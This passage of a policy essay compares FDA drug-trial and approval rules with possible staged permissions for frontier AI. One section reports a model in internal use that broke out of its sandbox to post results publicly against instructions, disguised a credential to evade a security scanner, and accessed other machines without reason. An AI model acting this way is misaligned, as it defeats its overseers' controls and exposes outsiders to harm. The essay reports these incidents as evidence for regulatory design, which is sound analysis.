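The team reported the death and the trial stopped. FDA inspectors then found that Gelsinger's ammonia level shortly before the infusion had been above the protocol's limit. They also found that earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions serious enough that the team should have paused the trial and told the agency promptly. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving high doses of a related virus. In January 2000 the FDA halted all human gene-therapy trials at the university's institute. The university later paid more than $500,000 to settle the government's civil claims, without admitting wrongdoing.

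The FDA had the legal power to suspend this trial before Gelsinger joined it. The earlier liver reactions might have given it a reason to do so, but they were reported too late for it to act. The case is the clearest argument for treating a failure to report as an offence even when the unreported injury turns out to be mild.

### Intellia's gene-editing trials

A more recent hold went much better. Intellia Therapeutics was running two Phase 3 trials of nex-z, a treatment that switches off a gene to reduce a harmful protein. The larger trial, MAGNITUDE, was for patients with heart damage from the protein, and more than 650 of an expected 1,200 had enrolled. MAGNITUDE-2 was much smaller and was for patients with nerve damage.

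There had been warnings of liver problems. BioSpace's *Intellia's CRISPR Gene Therapy Free To Move Forward* (2026) recounts that one patient had a significant rise in liver enzymes in 2022 and that Intellia reported a life-threatening case in May 2025. Stock analysts called the May 2025 case a "non-concern". In October 2025, another patient in MAGNITUDE developed life-threatening liver problems.

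According to Fierce Biotech's *After patient death, FDA lifts hold on 1 of 2 late-stage trials*, Intellia voluntarily paused dosing, and the FDA put both trials on hold in late October. The patient died soon afterwards, reportedly of septic shock. Given that cause and the patient's several other illnesses, the liver injury may not have been fatal by itself, but Intellia accepted that its treatment had probably caused the injury.

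The FDA lifted the hold on the smaller trial first, in late January 2026, after about three months. Intellia had agreed to monitor patients' livers more closely. BioSpace's *FDA Lifts One of Two Clinical Holds* quotes analysts who thought the agency was being more cautious about MAGNITUDE because its patients were older and there were far more of them.

The FDA had lifted the hold on MAGNITUDE by early March, a little over four months after it began. The conditions were stricter. Besides the extra liver tests, Intellia would give short courses of steroids to patients whose enzymes rose and exclude people with very weak hearts or recent cardiovascular instability.

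The hold could protect only future patients, because nex-z edits genes and its effects could not be undone in people who had already received it. Intellia had already stopped dosing, but the hold changed who could decide to restart. Intellia now had to persuade the FDA that it had dealt with a stated danger, and could expect an answer within 30 days of submitting a complete response. An AI developer that pauses its own training chooses its own reasons and decides for itself when the problem is fixed.

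## Approval to market a drug

A company that has finished its trials applies to sell the drug by filing a new drug application (NDA) or, for a biological product, a biologics license application (BLA). This time the FDA has to decide that the evidence is good enough.

### What the company must show

The company has to show that the drug works, that it is safe for the use on its label, and that the factory can make it consistently.

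By law, a new drug application (NDA) must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The law defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect claimed on its label, according to FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). A biologics license application (BLA) must show that the product is "safe, pure, and potent", and the FDA has long read "potent" to include effectiveness.

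A well-controlled trial separates the effect of the drug from other things that might make patients improve or seem to improve, such as the natural course of the disease, the placebo effect or a doctor's hopeful observations. Investigators usually assign patients at random to the drug or a comparison group, hide who is getting which, and choose the main outcome and the analysis in advance. Poor execution can disqualify a well-designed trial, for example if many patients drop out. The effect also has to matter to patients, because a very large trial can detect a benefit too small to justify taking the drug.

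Sponsors have traditionally run two such trials. The FDA's 2019 draft of the guidance listed two trials as the first way to meet the standard, while the 2026 draft lists one trial plus confirmatory evidence first. Under the new draft, either the single trial must be highly persuasive or the confirmatory evidence must be strong. Successful trials of the same drug in a closely related disease could count as strong confirmatory evidence.

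The chance that a drug works, given one successful trial, depends on how likely it was to work beforehand. Suppose that one in ten drugs works, and that a trial passes 90% of those that work and 2.5% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 drugs, 90 effective ones and about 22 ineffective ones would pass, so a fifth of the successes would be false. A second independent trial of the same quality would leave 81 effective drugs and, on average, less than one ineffective one. If half the drugs worked instead of one in ten, under 3% of the successes in a single trial would be false. The FDA may therefore expect a stricter statistical threshold when the earlier evidence is weak.

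All drugs have side effects, so the FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks under the conditions on the label. A drug with greater risks may need a larger and more certain benefit. The applicant must show that the drug is safe. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the FDA can refuse an application if tests show that the drug is unsafe, if they do not show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell.

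The company describes its manufacturing methods, facilities and quality controls in much more detail than a first trial requires. The FDA may inspect the factory before deciding. It can reject a drug that works well in trials if the company cannot reliably make the same drug for the market.

### The review clock and the complete response letter

The FDA has 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it then aims to decide on approval within ten months, or within six if the drug would be a significant improvement in treating a serious condition. The agency negotiated these goals with the industry, whose fees pay for much of the review. If the FDA misses a goal, the company still cannot sell the drug.

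During the review, the FDA may ask an advisory committee of outside experts for advice, which the agency does not have to follow. If the agency cannot approve the application as it stands, it sends a complete response letter listing the deficiencies. The company can then fix them and resubmit, withdraw the application, or ask for a hearing. The FDA aims to review a resubmission in two months if the changes are small and six if they are large, but a company that needs a new trial may take years to resubmit.

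A complete response letter blocks sales of the drug, but the company can continue to test it under its IND unless the FDA also finds grounds for a clinical hold.

### Approval for a stated use

The FDA approves a drug for one or more indications, which are the diseases or conditions named on the label. The label also gives the dose and may restrict the drug to certain patients. A doctor can legally prescribe an approved drug for something else, which is called off-label use, but the company generally may not promote it for that purpose.

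To add an indication, the company files a supplement to its application, with evidence for the new use. It may also need permission to run more trials. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a trial of a marketed drug is exempt from the IND rules only if it meets several conditions. For example, the sponsor must not intend the trial to support a new indication, and the trial must not use a dose or patient group that significantly increases the risks.

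Approval of a drug for one condition does not establish that it works for another. FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials had Divergent Results* (2017) describes the case of Qutenza, a skin patch made from the chemical that makes chilli peppers hot. The agency approved it in 2009 for nerve pain after shingles, and researchers then tried it on nerve pain caused by HIV. Most of the twelve patients in a pilot study reported much less pain, but only one of two larger randomised trials found a benefit. In 2012 an FDA advisory committee agreed that there was no substantial evidence that the patch worked for HIV patients.

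### How few drugs get from a first trial to approval

Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) used commercial databases covering more than 21,000 compounds from 2000 to 2015, and counted each pairing of a drug with a disease as a separate development programme. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives newer figures from the data firm Citeline, covering 2014 to 2023.

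| Step | Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015 | Norstella, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to Phase 2 | 66.4% | 47% |
| Phase 2 to Phase 3 | 58.3% | 28% |
| Phase 3 to approval | 59.0% | about 51% (55% reach filing, and 92% of those reach the market) |
| Phase 1 to approval | 13.8% | 6.7% |

Unfinished programmes make the overall rate in the older study lower than the product of the rates for its three steps. A drug that has passed Phase 1 and is still in Phase 2 counts as a Phase 1 success, but the overall figure leaves it out.

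The success rate appears to halve in this table largely because of how Wong and colleagues calculated their figure. They traced each programme through its phases, and if a drug had Phase 1 and Phase 3 trials on record but no Phase 2 trial, they assumed it had passed Phase 2. When they used the more common method of multiplying the observed rates for each phase, they got 6.9%, almost the same as the newer figure. Citeline's own series has fallen steadily, though, so there probably has been some decline.

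A drug's odds of approval depend heavily on the disease it treats or prevents. Wong and colleagues estimated the overall success rate at 3.4% for cancer drugs and 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases. In newer data, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, drugs for blood diseases had the highest rate (19.1%) and respiratory drugs the lowest (4.5%).

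By comparison, about 91% of the new INDs that the FDA's drug centre received in fiscal 2013 got through the first 30 days without a hold. The two groups differ, since some INDs are for academic research that nobody expects to lead to a product. But the gap is large enough to conclude that permission to begin a trial is very weak evidence that a drug will be approved for sale.

The FDA may still be right to let so many trials begin, because a drug can be safe enough to test on 40 volunteers and still be useless. Some programmes also end for business reasons, such as a competitor's better drug, but *Six decades of evidence*, a reply in a scientific dispute about animal testing, attributes about 77% of reported clinical failures to biological factors.

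The FDA's final review accounts for few of the failures. According to Norstella's figures, 92% of the programmes that reach filing are eventually approved. Companies know roughly what the agency will require for marketing approval, so they usually abandon weak drugs long before a reviewer would see an application.

### Two drugs that looked good in Phase 2

In January 2017, when there was growing interest in approving products without Phase 3 trials, the FDA published case studies of 22 products that had looked promising in Phase 2. In Phase 3, 14 did not prove effective, one had a safety problem, and seven had both problems. The cases show that promising Phase 2 results can be misleading, but FDA staff picked them to illustrate what large trials can reveal, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

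Torcetrapib was a heart drug from Pfizer. It blocked an enzyme that moves cholesterol from HDL, the so-called good form, to LDL, the bad form. People with more HDL and less LDL tend to have fewer heart attacks. In Phase 2 the drug raised HDL and lowered LDL, but it sometimes raised blood pressure slightly.

The Phase 3 trial enrolled more than 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease and gave them either torcetrapib or a placebo, along with a standard cholesterol drug. Torcetrapib again improved cholesterol levels, but those who took it were 25% more likely to have a major cardiac event and 58% more likely to die than those on the placebo. The trial ended three years early. By then Pfizer had reportedly spent over $800 million on the drug.

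Eli Lilly developed semagacestat to treat Alzheimer's disease. Patients have a build-up of the protein amyloid-beta in the brain, and the drug blocked an enzyme that helps to make it. In a 14-week Phase 2 trial, levels of the protein in patients' blood fell. Phase 3 was meant to follow more than 1,500 patients for 18 months, but it ended early because patients on the drug were losing their mental abilities faster than those on the placebo. They also had at least twice the risk of skin cancer.

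In both cases, the Phase 2 trials measured a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory result that researchers hoped would predict how patients would fare. The drugs improved these measurements but made patients worse. The FDA does accept well-tested surrogates for ordinary approval, and it can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. But if a regulator had let companies sell torcetrapib on the Phase 2 evidence, many more people would have taken a drug that increased their risk of death.

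### The two permissions compared

| | Permission to experiment (IND) | Permission to market (NDA or BLA) |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Is the risk to the people in this trial reasonable? In later phases, can the trial also answer its scientific question? | Does the drug work, and do its benefits outweigh its risks for the use on the label? |
| Evidence | Laboratory and animal studies, manufacturing data, the trial plan and any earlier human experience | Adequate and well-controlled human trials, safety data and proof of consistent manufacture |
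| Who is protected | Mainly the trial subjects | Mainly future patients |
| Effect of the regulator's silence | The first trial may begin after 30 days if the IRB has approved it | The drug stays off the market |
| People exposed | Usually 20 to 80 in Phase 1, rising to several thousand in Phase 3 | No fixed limit, and potentially millions |
| Means of reversal | A clinical hold, which the FDA can impose by telephone, or termination of the IND | Label changes, restrictions on use, or withdrawal, normally after the company has had the chance of a hearing |

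The number of people exposed helps justify the different defaults, and so does the ease of reversal. The FDA can stop a trial within hours, but withdrawing a drug that pharmacies across the country already stock takes much longer.

### No sales before approval

The two permissions stay separate only because the Code of Federal Regulations bars companies from using a trial to promote or sell a drug. Researchers may still publish their findings and discuss them in the press, but nobody acting for the sponsor may use those findings to advertise the drug as safe or effective for the use under study.

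Sponsors usually supply the drug free. To charge for its own drug in a trial, a sponsor must satisfy the FDA on three points:

- there is evidence that the drug might offer a significant advantage over available products;
- the trial data are essential for getting the drug approved, or for a significant change to the label of an approved drug;
- the drug is so expensive for the sponsor to provide that the trial could not go ahead without charging.

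The sponsor may then recover direct costs such as ingredients, labour and shipping, but not the cost of its research or of a factory built mainly for later commercial production. An independent accountant must approve the calculation, and the FDA can withdraw its authorisation if charging interferes with the drug's development.

These rules give the company a strong reason to finish its trials and apply for approval, since it cannot profit from the drug until it does. A staged system for AI would also need a rule on whether a developer with permission only to experiment could sell access to the model or use it for profitable work.

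### Expanded access

Some patients cannot wait for approval. If they are too ill to qualify for a trial, or live too far from one, they may be able to get the drug through expanded access, often called compassionate use. Expanded access is meant to treat the patient, whereas a trial is meant to produce knowledge about the drug.

The FDA allows expanded access only for a serious or immediately life-threatening condition with no comparable or satisfactory alternative treatment. The possible benefit must justify the risk, and supplying the drug must not interfere with the trials that could support its approval. Few patients would join a trial and risk getting a placebo if they could easily get the drug outside it.

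A doctor can request the drug for a single patient, and in an emergency the FDA can agree by telephone and receive the paperwork later. Other programmes cover intermediate-sized groups and, when the evidence is further advanced, large numbers of patients. Patients must still give informed consent, and an IRB is involved, although in an emergency the doctor may notify it afterwards. The FDA cannot force a company to supply the drug, and some companies refuse because they have too little of it or worry about how an injury would affect their application.

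The rules on charging are slightly looser here than in trials. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the company does not have to show that the drug is extraordinarily expensive, but it must give reasonable assurance that charging will not delay development. For a large programme, it must show that enough people have joined the trials needed for approval and that development is making adequate progress. It may also recover the cost of monitoring and administering the larger programmes. Permission to charge lasts up to a year, and the FDA can renew it.

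Since 2018, the federal Right to Try Act has let some patients take an unapproved drug without permission from the FDA or an IRB, and without either kind of evidence required for marketing. The patients must have a life-threatening condition, have run out of approved treatments, and be unable to join a trial. The drug must have completed a Phase 1 trial and still be in active development, and the company must agree to provide it.

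### After approval

The FDA continues to supervise a drug after approving it, because even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If a side effect affects one person in 20,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take the drug has only about a 14% chance of including even one case. Among a million users, about 50 would suffer it.

Companies must keep reporting injuries after launch and tell the FDA within 15 days about any that are both serious and unexpected. When a new danger emerges, the company can add a warning to the label, and the FDA can order a change if the company does not act. The agency can also restrict how doctors use a drug.

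The FDA sometimes restricts how a drug can be used when it first approves the drug. In the Phase 3 trials of olanzapine pamoate, a long-acting injection for schizophrenia, some patients became heavily sedated or confused, or lost consciousness, within hours of a dose. This happened after 0.07% of injections, but it affected about 1.2% of patients. The drug clearly worked, and it could help people who often forgot or refused their pills. The FDA recounts that it approved the drug on condition that health workers observe every patient for three hours after each injection.

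The FDA may also want studies after approval. It distinguishes postmarketing requirements, which the company must do by law, from postmarketing commitments, which the company has agreed to but no statute or regulation requires. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* explains that the word "commitment" covered both until 2008, and that about 90% of the postmarketing studies from 1990 to 2004 were not legally required. A 2007 law gave the FDA broader power to require studies and, according to Mezher (2017), in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*, to warn or fine companies that do not comply.

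Companies have not always completed these studies promptly. Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, found that five years after the 2008 drug approvals, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 postmarketing commitments (31%). But a more recent study, reported by Al-Faruque (2026) in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, found that companies completed their postmarketing studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them.

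These results are hard to compare because the older study counted individual commitments after a fixed five years, while the newer figure is a share of drugs. An unfulfilled study also doesn't always mean that a company broke its commitment. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* notes that the FDA can release a company from a study that is no longer feasible or would no longer produce useful data. Most companies seem to do the work eventually, but a regulator who approves a drug now in exchange for evidence later may wait more than five years for it.

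If the evidence is unfavorable, the FDA can withdraw its approval. It normally has to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing first, but the government can suspend approval immediately if there is an imminent hazard to public health. Many companies voluntarily stop selling the drug before the FDA withdraws approval.

Withdrawing a drug's approval can take years if the company contests it, whereas the FDA can put a trial on hold with a phone call. In 2011 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker ran a further trial. That trial found no benefit in 2019, and the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020. The company contested the proposal, and the approval did not end until April 2023. Doctors could therefore keep prescribing the drug for about four years after the trial had failed.

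## Which stage of AI development resembles a clinical trial

If AI regulation copied the IND, somebody would have to decide which step in building a model corresponds to the first human dose. The argument for looking for such a step goes like this:

1. Drug law requires permission before the first human trial because that is when a drug can begin to harm people.
2. AI regulation should likewise require permission before a frontier model can begin to harm people outside the company building it.
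3. So regulators need to find the earliest stage of development at which a model can harm outsiders, and require the first permission there.

The premise about drug law fits the rules, which require an IND from the first human subject but not for ordinary laboratory work. However, the Code of Federal Regulations counts some test-tube products as investigational drugs. The IND rules can apply to an experimental biological product used to diagnose patients even if it never touches them, presumably because a wrong result could lead to the wrong treatment. Blood-grouping serum and two similar products are exempt if the test only confirms a diagnosis from an established method, in which case an error would do less damage. The requirement therefore depends on whether a person could be harmed, even if the product never leaves the laboratory.

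The premise about AI is easier to dispute, because it replaces human subjects with outsiders. Applied literally to AI, the drug rule would require permission whenever a person first uses a model. It would cover an engineer who asks a harmless model a question on a disconnected computer, but not an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) working on the internet overnight with nobody watching. A drug acts inside the body of the person who takes it, but a model can affect people who have never heard of it. It could also harm the company's staff, but they know they are working with an experimental system.

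Someone could also object that drug law doesn't require an IND for every danger in drug development. If a solvent tank explodes at the factory, workplace and environmental law apply. Computer crime laws might similarly apply to an AI company whose agent breaks into a stranger's server. But those laws mostly deal with harm after it has happened, while an IND is meant to check the plan first. The objection is fairly convincing for small harms that a company can repair or pay for, and much less so for the severe harms that people fear from frontier models.

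A model can harm outsiders in at least four ways: it can act on their computers over a network, someone can steal its weights, outsiders can misuse it, and it can write faulty code that ends up in products people rely on. Which of these can happen depends on the stage of development.

### A sealed pretraining run

Suppose a developer trains a model on computers with no outside connection. The model only predicts text. It has no tools, and nobody uses it yet.

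Training an AI model most closely resembles inventing and manufacturing a compound, which doesn't require an investigational new drug application (IND). During training, the model can't act on anyone's computer, and no outsider can use it.

The comparison does not hold for theft. Someone who steals an experimental drug gets a limited supply and has to work out how to make more, while someone who copies a model's weights can run as many copies as their computers allow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, continuous monitoring and a requirement for several people to approve access among its protections for unreleased weights. Its definition of severe risk covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so the company accepts that a model can be dangerous before anyone uses it.

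Under the exposure argument, a sealed run would not need permission, but the exemption should apply only if the run is actually sealed. Similarly, drug law's laboratory exemption covers only drugs intended solely for laboratory use and shipped under the relevant rules.

### A reinforcement learning run with network access

In an RL run, the model takes actions as well as predicting text. If its task is to repair a program, it might download software, query a website or log in to a server. If the run has a network connection, thousands of these attempts, including ones that go wrong, can reach other people's computers.

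The closest drug stage is Phase 1 because outsiders are now exposed to risk, even though the purpose of the training run is still to make the product, as in laboratory work.

A Phase 1 trial starts with a few people and a low dose, and the investigators watch what happens before going further. An RL run may make many attempts at once, and it reinforces whatever scores well, which could include finding ways around obstacles. Developers could imitate the trial's caution by starting with no network access, moving to a simulated network, then allowing a few approved websites, and checking the model's behaviour before each expansion.

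Network access is also hard to define. Developers commonly run models in a sandbox, a restricted software environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside. A laboratory rat won't try to expose people to the drug it is given, but a model trained to finish tasks may look for a way out of its sandbox. A rule that covered only runs with intended network access would miss this risk, so it would be safer to cover any run in which the model can execute code on a machine that could reach the internet if the sandbox failed.

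Unreleased models have already harmed an outside organisation. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after the discovery.

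### An internal coding agent

A developer's own programmers can use an unreleased model to write software. This again seems closest to a Phase 1 drug trial, with the programmers as the volunteers.

Drug law treats any use of an unapproved drug as an experiment. If a company gave its programmers an unapproved alertness pill to help them work faster, it would need an IND, whatever it called the arrangement. Under a similar rule for AI, the developer could not excuse itself by saying that its staff are working and nobody is running an experiment.

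But programmers who take a pill bear most of the risk themselves. When they use a coding agent, much of the risk falls on other people, such as customers who run its code or companies whose systems it can reach.

Internal use can also be far larger than a Phase 1 trial. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000. A second system checks the agents' work afterwards. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human.

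These are Anthropic's own figures, and a blocked action was not necessarily dangerous. The agents may also include models the public can already use. Still, Anthropic's staff can read only a tiny share of what its agents do, whereas the doctors in a Phase 1 trial can examine every volunteer.

Current safeguards for internal use are patchy. OpenAI's framework covers models the company has deployed externally, but it covers internal models only "in some cases," when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The company itself decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to keep developing a model and using it internally. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models. Andrš argues that the European Union's AI Act may already apply to models that a company never releases.

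### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes what one unreleased model did inside the company. OpenAI had designed this general-purpose model to work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry.

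During limited, monitored internal use, an OpenAI model behaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

In one incident during an internal evaluation, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox should have blocked this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it and posted its result publicly.

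OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by a model from Anthropic, a rival company.

In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to retrieve these private solutions from the system running the evaluation. A security scanner stopped the first attempt after detecting an access credential. To get around the scanner, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running. It stated this purpose both to the user and in its written reasoning.

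OpenAI describes no injury or damage from either incident, and the leaked result helped other entrants. But an unreleased model acted on a public website against its instructions, and closing the submission did not undo the disclosure.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can lead to a result that nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. Users also got better tools for inspecting long sessions.

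To test the new monitoring, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model logged in to other machines under its user's account without a good reason, and tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on its machine, but the command timed out first.

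OpenAI then restored limited access. When it published its account several weeks later, it had seen no further serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

Phase 1 trials exist for much the same reason. A small group takes a drug that looked acceptable in the laboratory, and researchers learn what the laboratory tests missed. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers also need limited deployment, close monitoring and the ability to stop. Some of the evidence for safety can only come from use, which is a good reason not to demand proof of safety before any internal use.

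It is a much weaker reason to let the developer decide alone. OpenAI tested the safeguards on the kind of incident that had prompted them, which reveals little about new kinds of misbehaviour. The company also acknowledges that the model might not have repeated the bad action in a rerun anyway, and it gives no failure rates. By its own account, OpenAI decided on its own that the problem was fixed, which a drug company under a clinical hold could not do.

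### What an unreleased model is worth to its developer

An investigational drug earns its maker almost nothing, but an AI company can put an unreleased model to work immediately.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives some idea of the value, though all its internal figures are self-reported. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it.

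These figures don't show how much of the work came from unreleased models. A March poll of 130 research staff is more useful here because it covered Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic's staff could use before outsiders. The median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with it as with no AI at all, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. More importantly, the poll did not measure the advantage of having Mythos Preview early, which was the difference between that model and the ones already on sale, since Anthropic's rivals had AI too.

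In September, Anthropic published figures on research as well as coding. Mint reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person monitors it. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. The company based its ratings on internal records, including Slack messages.

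Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier claim attributed to Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic's newer figure of 80% covers only production code and leaves out scripts and experiments that the higher estimate included.

Even if the real benefit is a fraction of what the staff say it is, a drug company gets nothing comparable, since a gout pill doesn't help chemists design the next one. If an AI company needed permission only at release, it could use its best model to build a better one, and the regulator might never examine either. Most developers still need paying customers, so they will probably release many of their models. But a ban on selling unapproved products, like the one in drug law, would restrain an AI company much less than a drug company, because an AI company can profit from a model without selling it.

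### A preview for chosen partners

Developers sometimes give a model to selected outsiders before, or instead of, releasing it to everyone. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave chosen organisations access to Mythos Preview to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic reports that the model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks.

A preview resembles a Phase 2 trial in that more people use the product and the developer learns from the results. But if its main purpose is to help the recipients, it is closer to expanded access, and similar conditions would make sense. Recipients should have a serious need that existing models can't meet, and the preview should not replace the testing required for wider release.

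Expanded access generally requires the FDA's agreement and involves an institutional review board, whereas an AI developer can usually choose its own partners and set its own terms.

The risk also falls on different people. A patient who takes an unapproved cancer drug bears most of it personally. A partner that finds thousands of software flaws has a list that criminals would like to steal, which puts the software's users at risk until the flaws are patched. Anthropic says patching flaws, rather than finding them, is now the bottleneck in cyber defence. The preview may still reduce the total danger, since criminals could find many of the same flaws with other models, but this depends on how quickly the flaws are patched.

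Drug law lets a company charge for a large expanded-access programme only if its trials are on track. Without a similar rule, an AI developer could run ever larger paid previews and never apply for full release. Some of these previews would count as test marketing under drug law, which forbids it.

If the developer already had permission for internal use, allowing a preview would expand that permission. The closest procedure in drug law is adding a new trial to an existing IND. The regulator would need to scrutinize the new partners but would not have to restart its review.

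### A public release

Public release corresponds to marketing approval and exposes the most people to the model. But by then the model may have been acting on the outside world for months, so requiring permission only at release would be too late.

The match with marketing approval is imperfect too. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it much faster than a drug company can pull a drug from pharmacies. If it publishes the weights, though, it can't recall the copies. Regulators also approve a drug for a short list of uses, while people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything.

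The United States may already have a system of permission to release AI models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's framework as a de facto licensing system for models. The government has not published the framework, so outsiders do not know which models it covers.

### Whether training itself is the dangerous act

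Under the exposure argument, a developer could train a sealed model of any size without permission. The opposing view is that training is the dangerous act and should require permission. Carpenter and Ezell raise this possibility because of the risk of theft. A model might also do something harmful during training. These two risks vary a good deal across the five cases.

| Case | Danger from theft | Danger from the model's own actions | What permission before training would add |
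|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed pretraining run | Yes, once the weights are good enough to be useful | Very little, because the model has no tools | A check on security before there is anything to steal |
| RL run with network access | Yes | Yes | Little, because the exposure argument already requires permission here |
| Internal coding agent | Yes, and more people and machines may have access | Yes | Little, because some behaviour appears only in use |
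| Preview for chosen partners | Yes, though partners may never receive the weights | Yes, and partners could misuse it | Little, because nobody may yet know who the partners will be |
| Public release | Yes, unless the developer publishes the weights, in which case nobody needs to steal them | Yes, and anyone could misuse it | Little, because the regulator can't yet see the finished product |

The exposure argument already requires permission for an RL run that could affect outsiders, so harmful actions during training do not count against it. The two views disagree mainly about sealed runs, where the danger is theft.

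The risk of theft is a good reason to require strong security but a weaker reason to review every model before training, because a regulator can inspect a datacentre's locks, staff checks and access records without knowing what the next model will be able to do. Of the three options that Carpenter and Ezell mention, approval for the datacentre therefore seems to fit this danger better than approval for each large training run or each later modification. Similarly, laboratories that hold certain dangerous viruses need official permission and proper security even if nobody plans to test anything on people.

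A supporter of requiring permission before training could reply that training is easier to police than internal use. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a large run uses so much computing power that the companies providing the computers may notice an unreported one. An outsider would find it harder to notice that a developer has begun using a finished model internally. If regulators can detect training but not internal use, a rule that applies too early may be better than one that applies at the right stage but can't be enforced. But training may also be hard to detect. Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

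Pretraining runs may also become harder to isolate. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours it found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix. An existing model with tools was therefore working inside the company's training system. A new model could be cut off from the internet and still be within reach of an older model that is connected. Under the exposure argument, the older model's work would then require permission, even though the new model can't yet do anything.

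Before a training run that really is sealed, a regulator could examine the security plan but could not test the model, which would not yet exist.

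## Evidence available before a trial or a training run

A company that files an IND already has the drug. It can check the compound's purity, test it in rats and dogs, and send investigators the same substance the animals received. Before a training run, the model it will produce does not exist, so the developer can test only substitutes, such as smaller models trained in a similar way, its previous model, or the model the run will start from.

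The gap is widest in pretraining, which starts from random weights. An RL run starts from a working model, which the developer can test beforehand for as long as it likes. But unlike a drug trial, which tests a fixed compound, an RL run is meant to change the model, so those results become less relevant as training goes on. Developers can save copies during the run, called checkpoints, and test each one before continuing.

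Drug companies also have to extrapolate, in their case from animals to people. They have a standard method for doing this and know roughly how often it fails.

### From a rat to a first human dose

In 2005 the FDA published a method for choosing the first dose in healthy adults. The sponsor starts with the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals, for example 50 mg per kilogram of body weight in rats.

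Small animals usually clear a drug faster for their weight than people do, so the sponsor can't give people the same 50 mg/kg. The FDA's method scales the dose by body surface area. Each species has a factor equal to its typical weight in kilograms divided by its surface area in square metres. The factor is 6 for a rat and 37 for an adult human.

- Equivalent human dose: 50 × 6/37 ≈ 8.1 mg/kg
- Starting dose after dividing by a safety factor of 10: about 0.8 mg/kg
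- Starting dose for a 60 kg adult: about 49 mg

Sponsors usually test a second species, and by default they base the starting dose on whichever species gives the lower human dose. If the highest dose that showed no harm in dogs (factor 20) were 10 mg/kg, the starting dose would fall to about 0.54 mg/kg, or 32 mg for the same adult.

The factor of 10 is a convention that allows for people being more sensitive to the drug than the animals. The FDA advises a larger factor if, for example, the injuries in animals were irreversible or came without warning signs, the drug acts on a new target in the body, or the available animals are poor models for it. The sponsor should also consider a lower starting dose if the calculated one is well above the dose expected to have an effect.

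### Fialuridine and TGN1412

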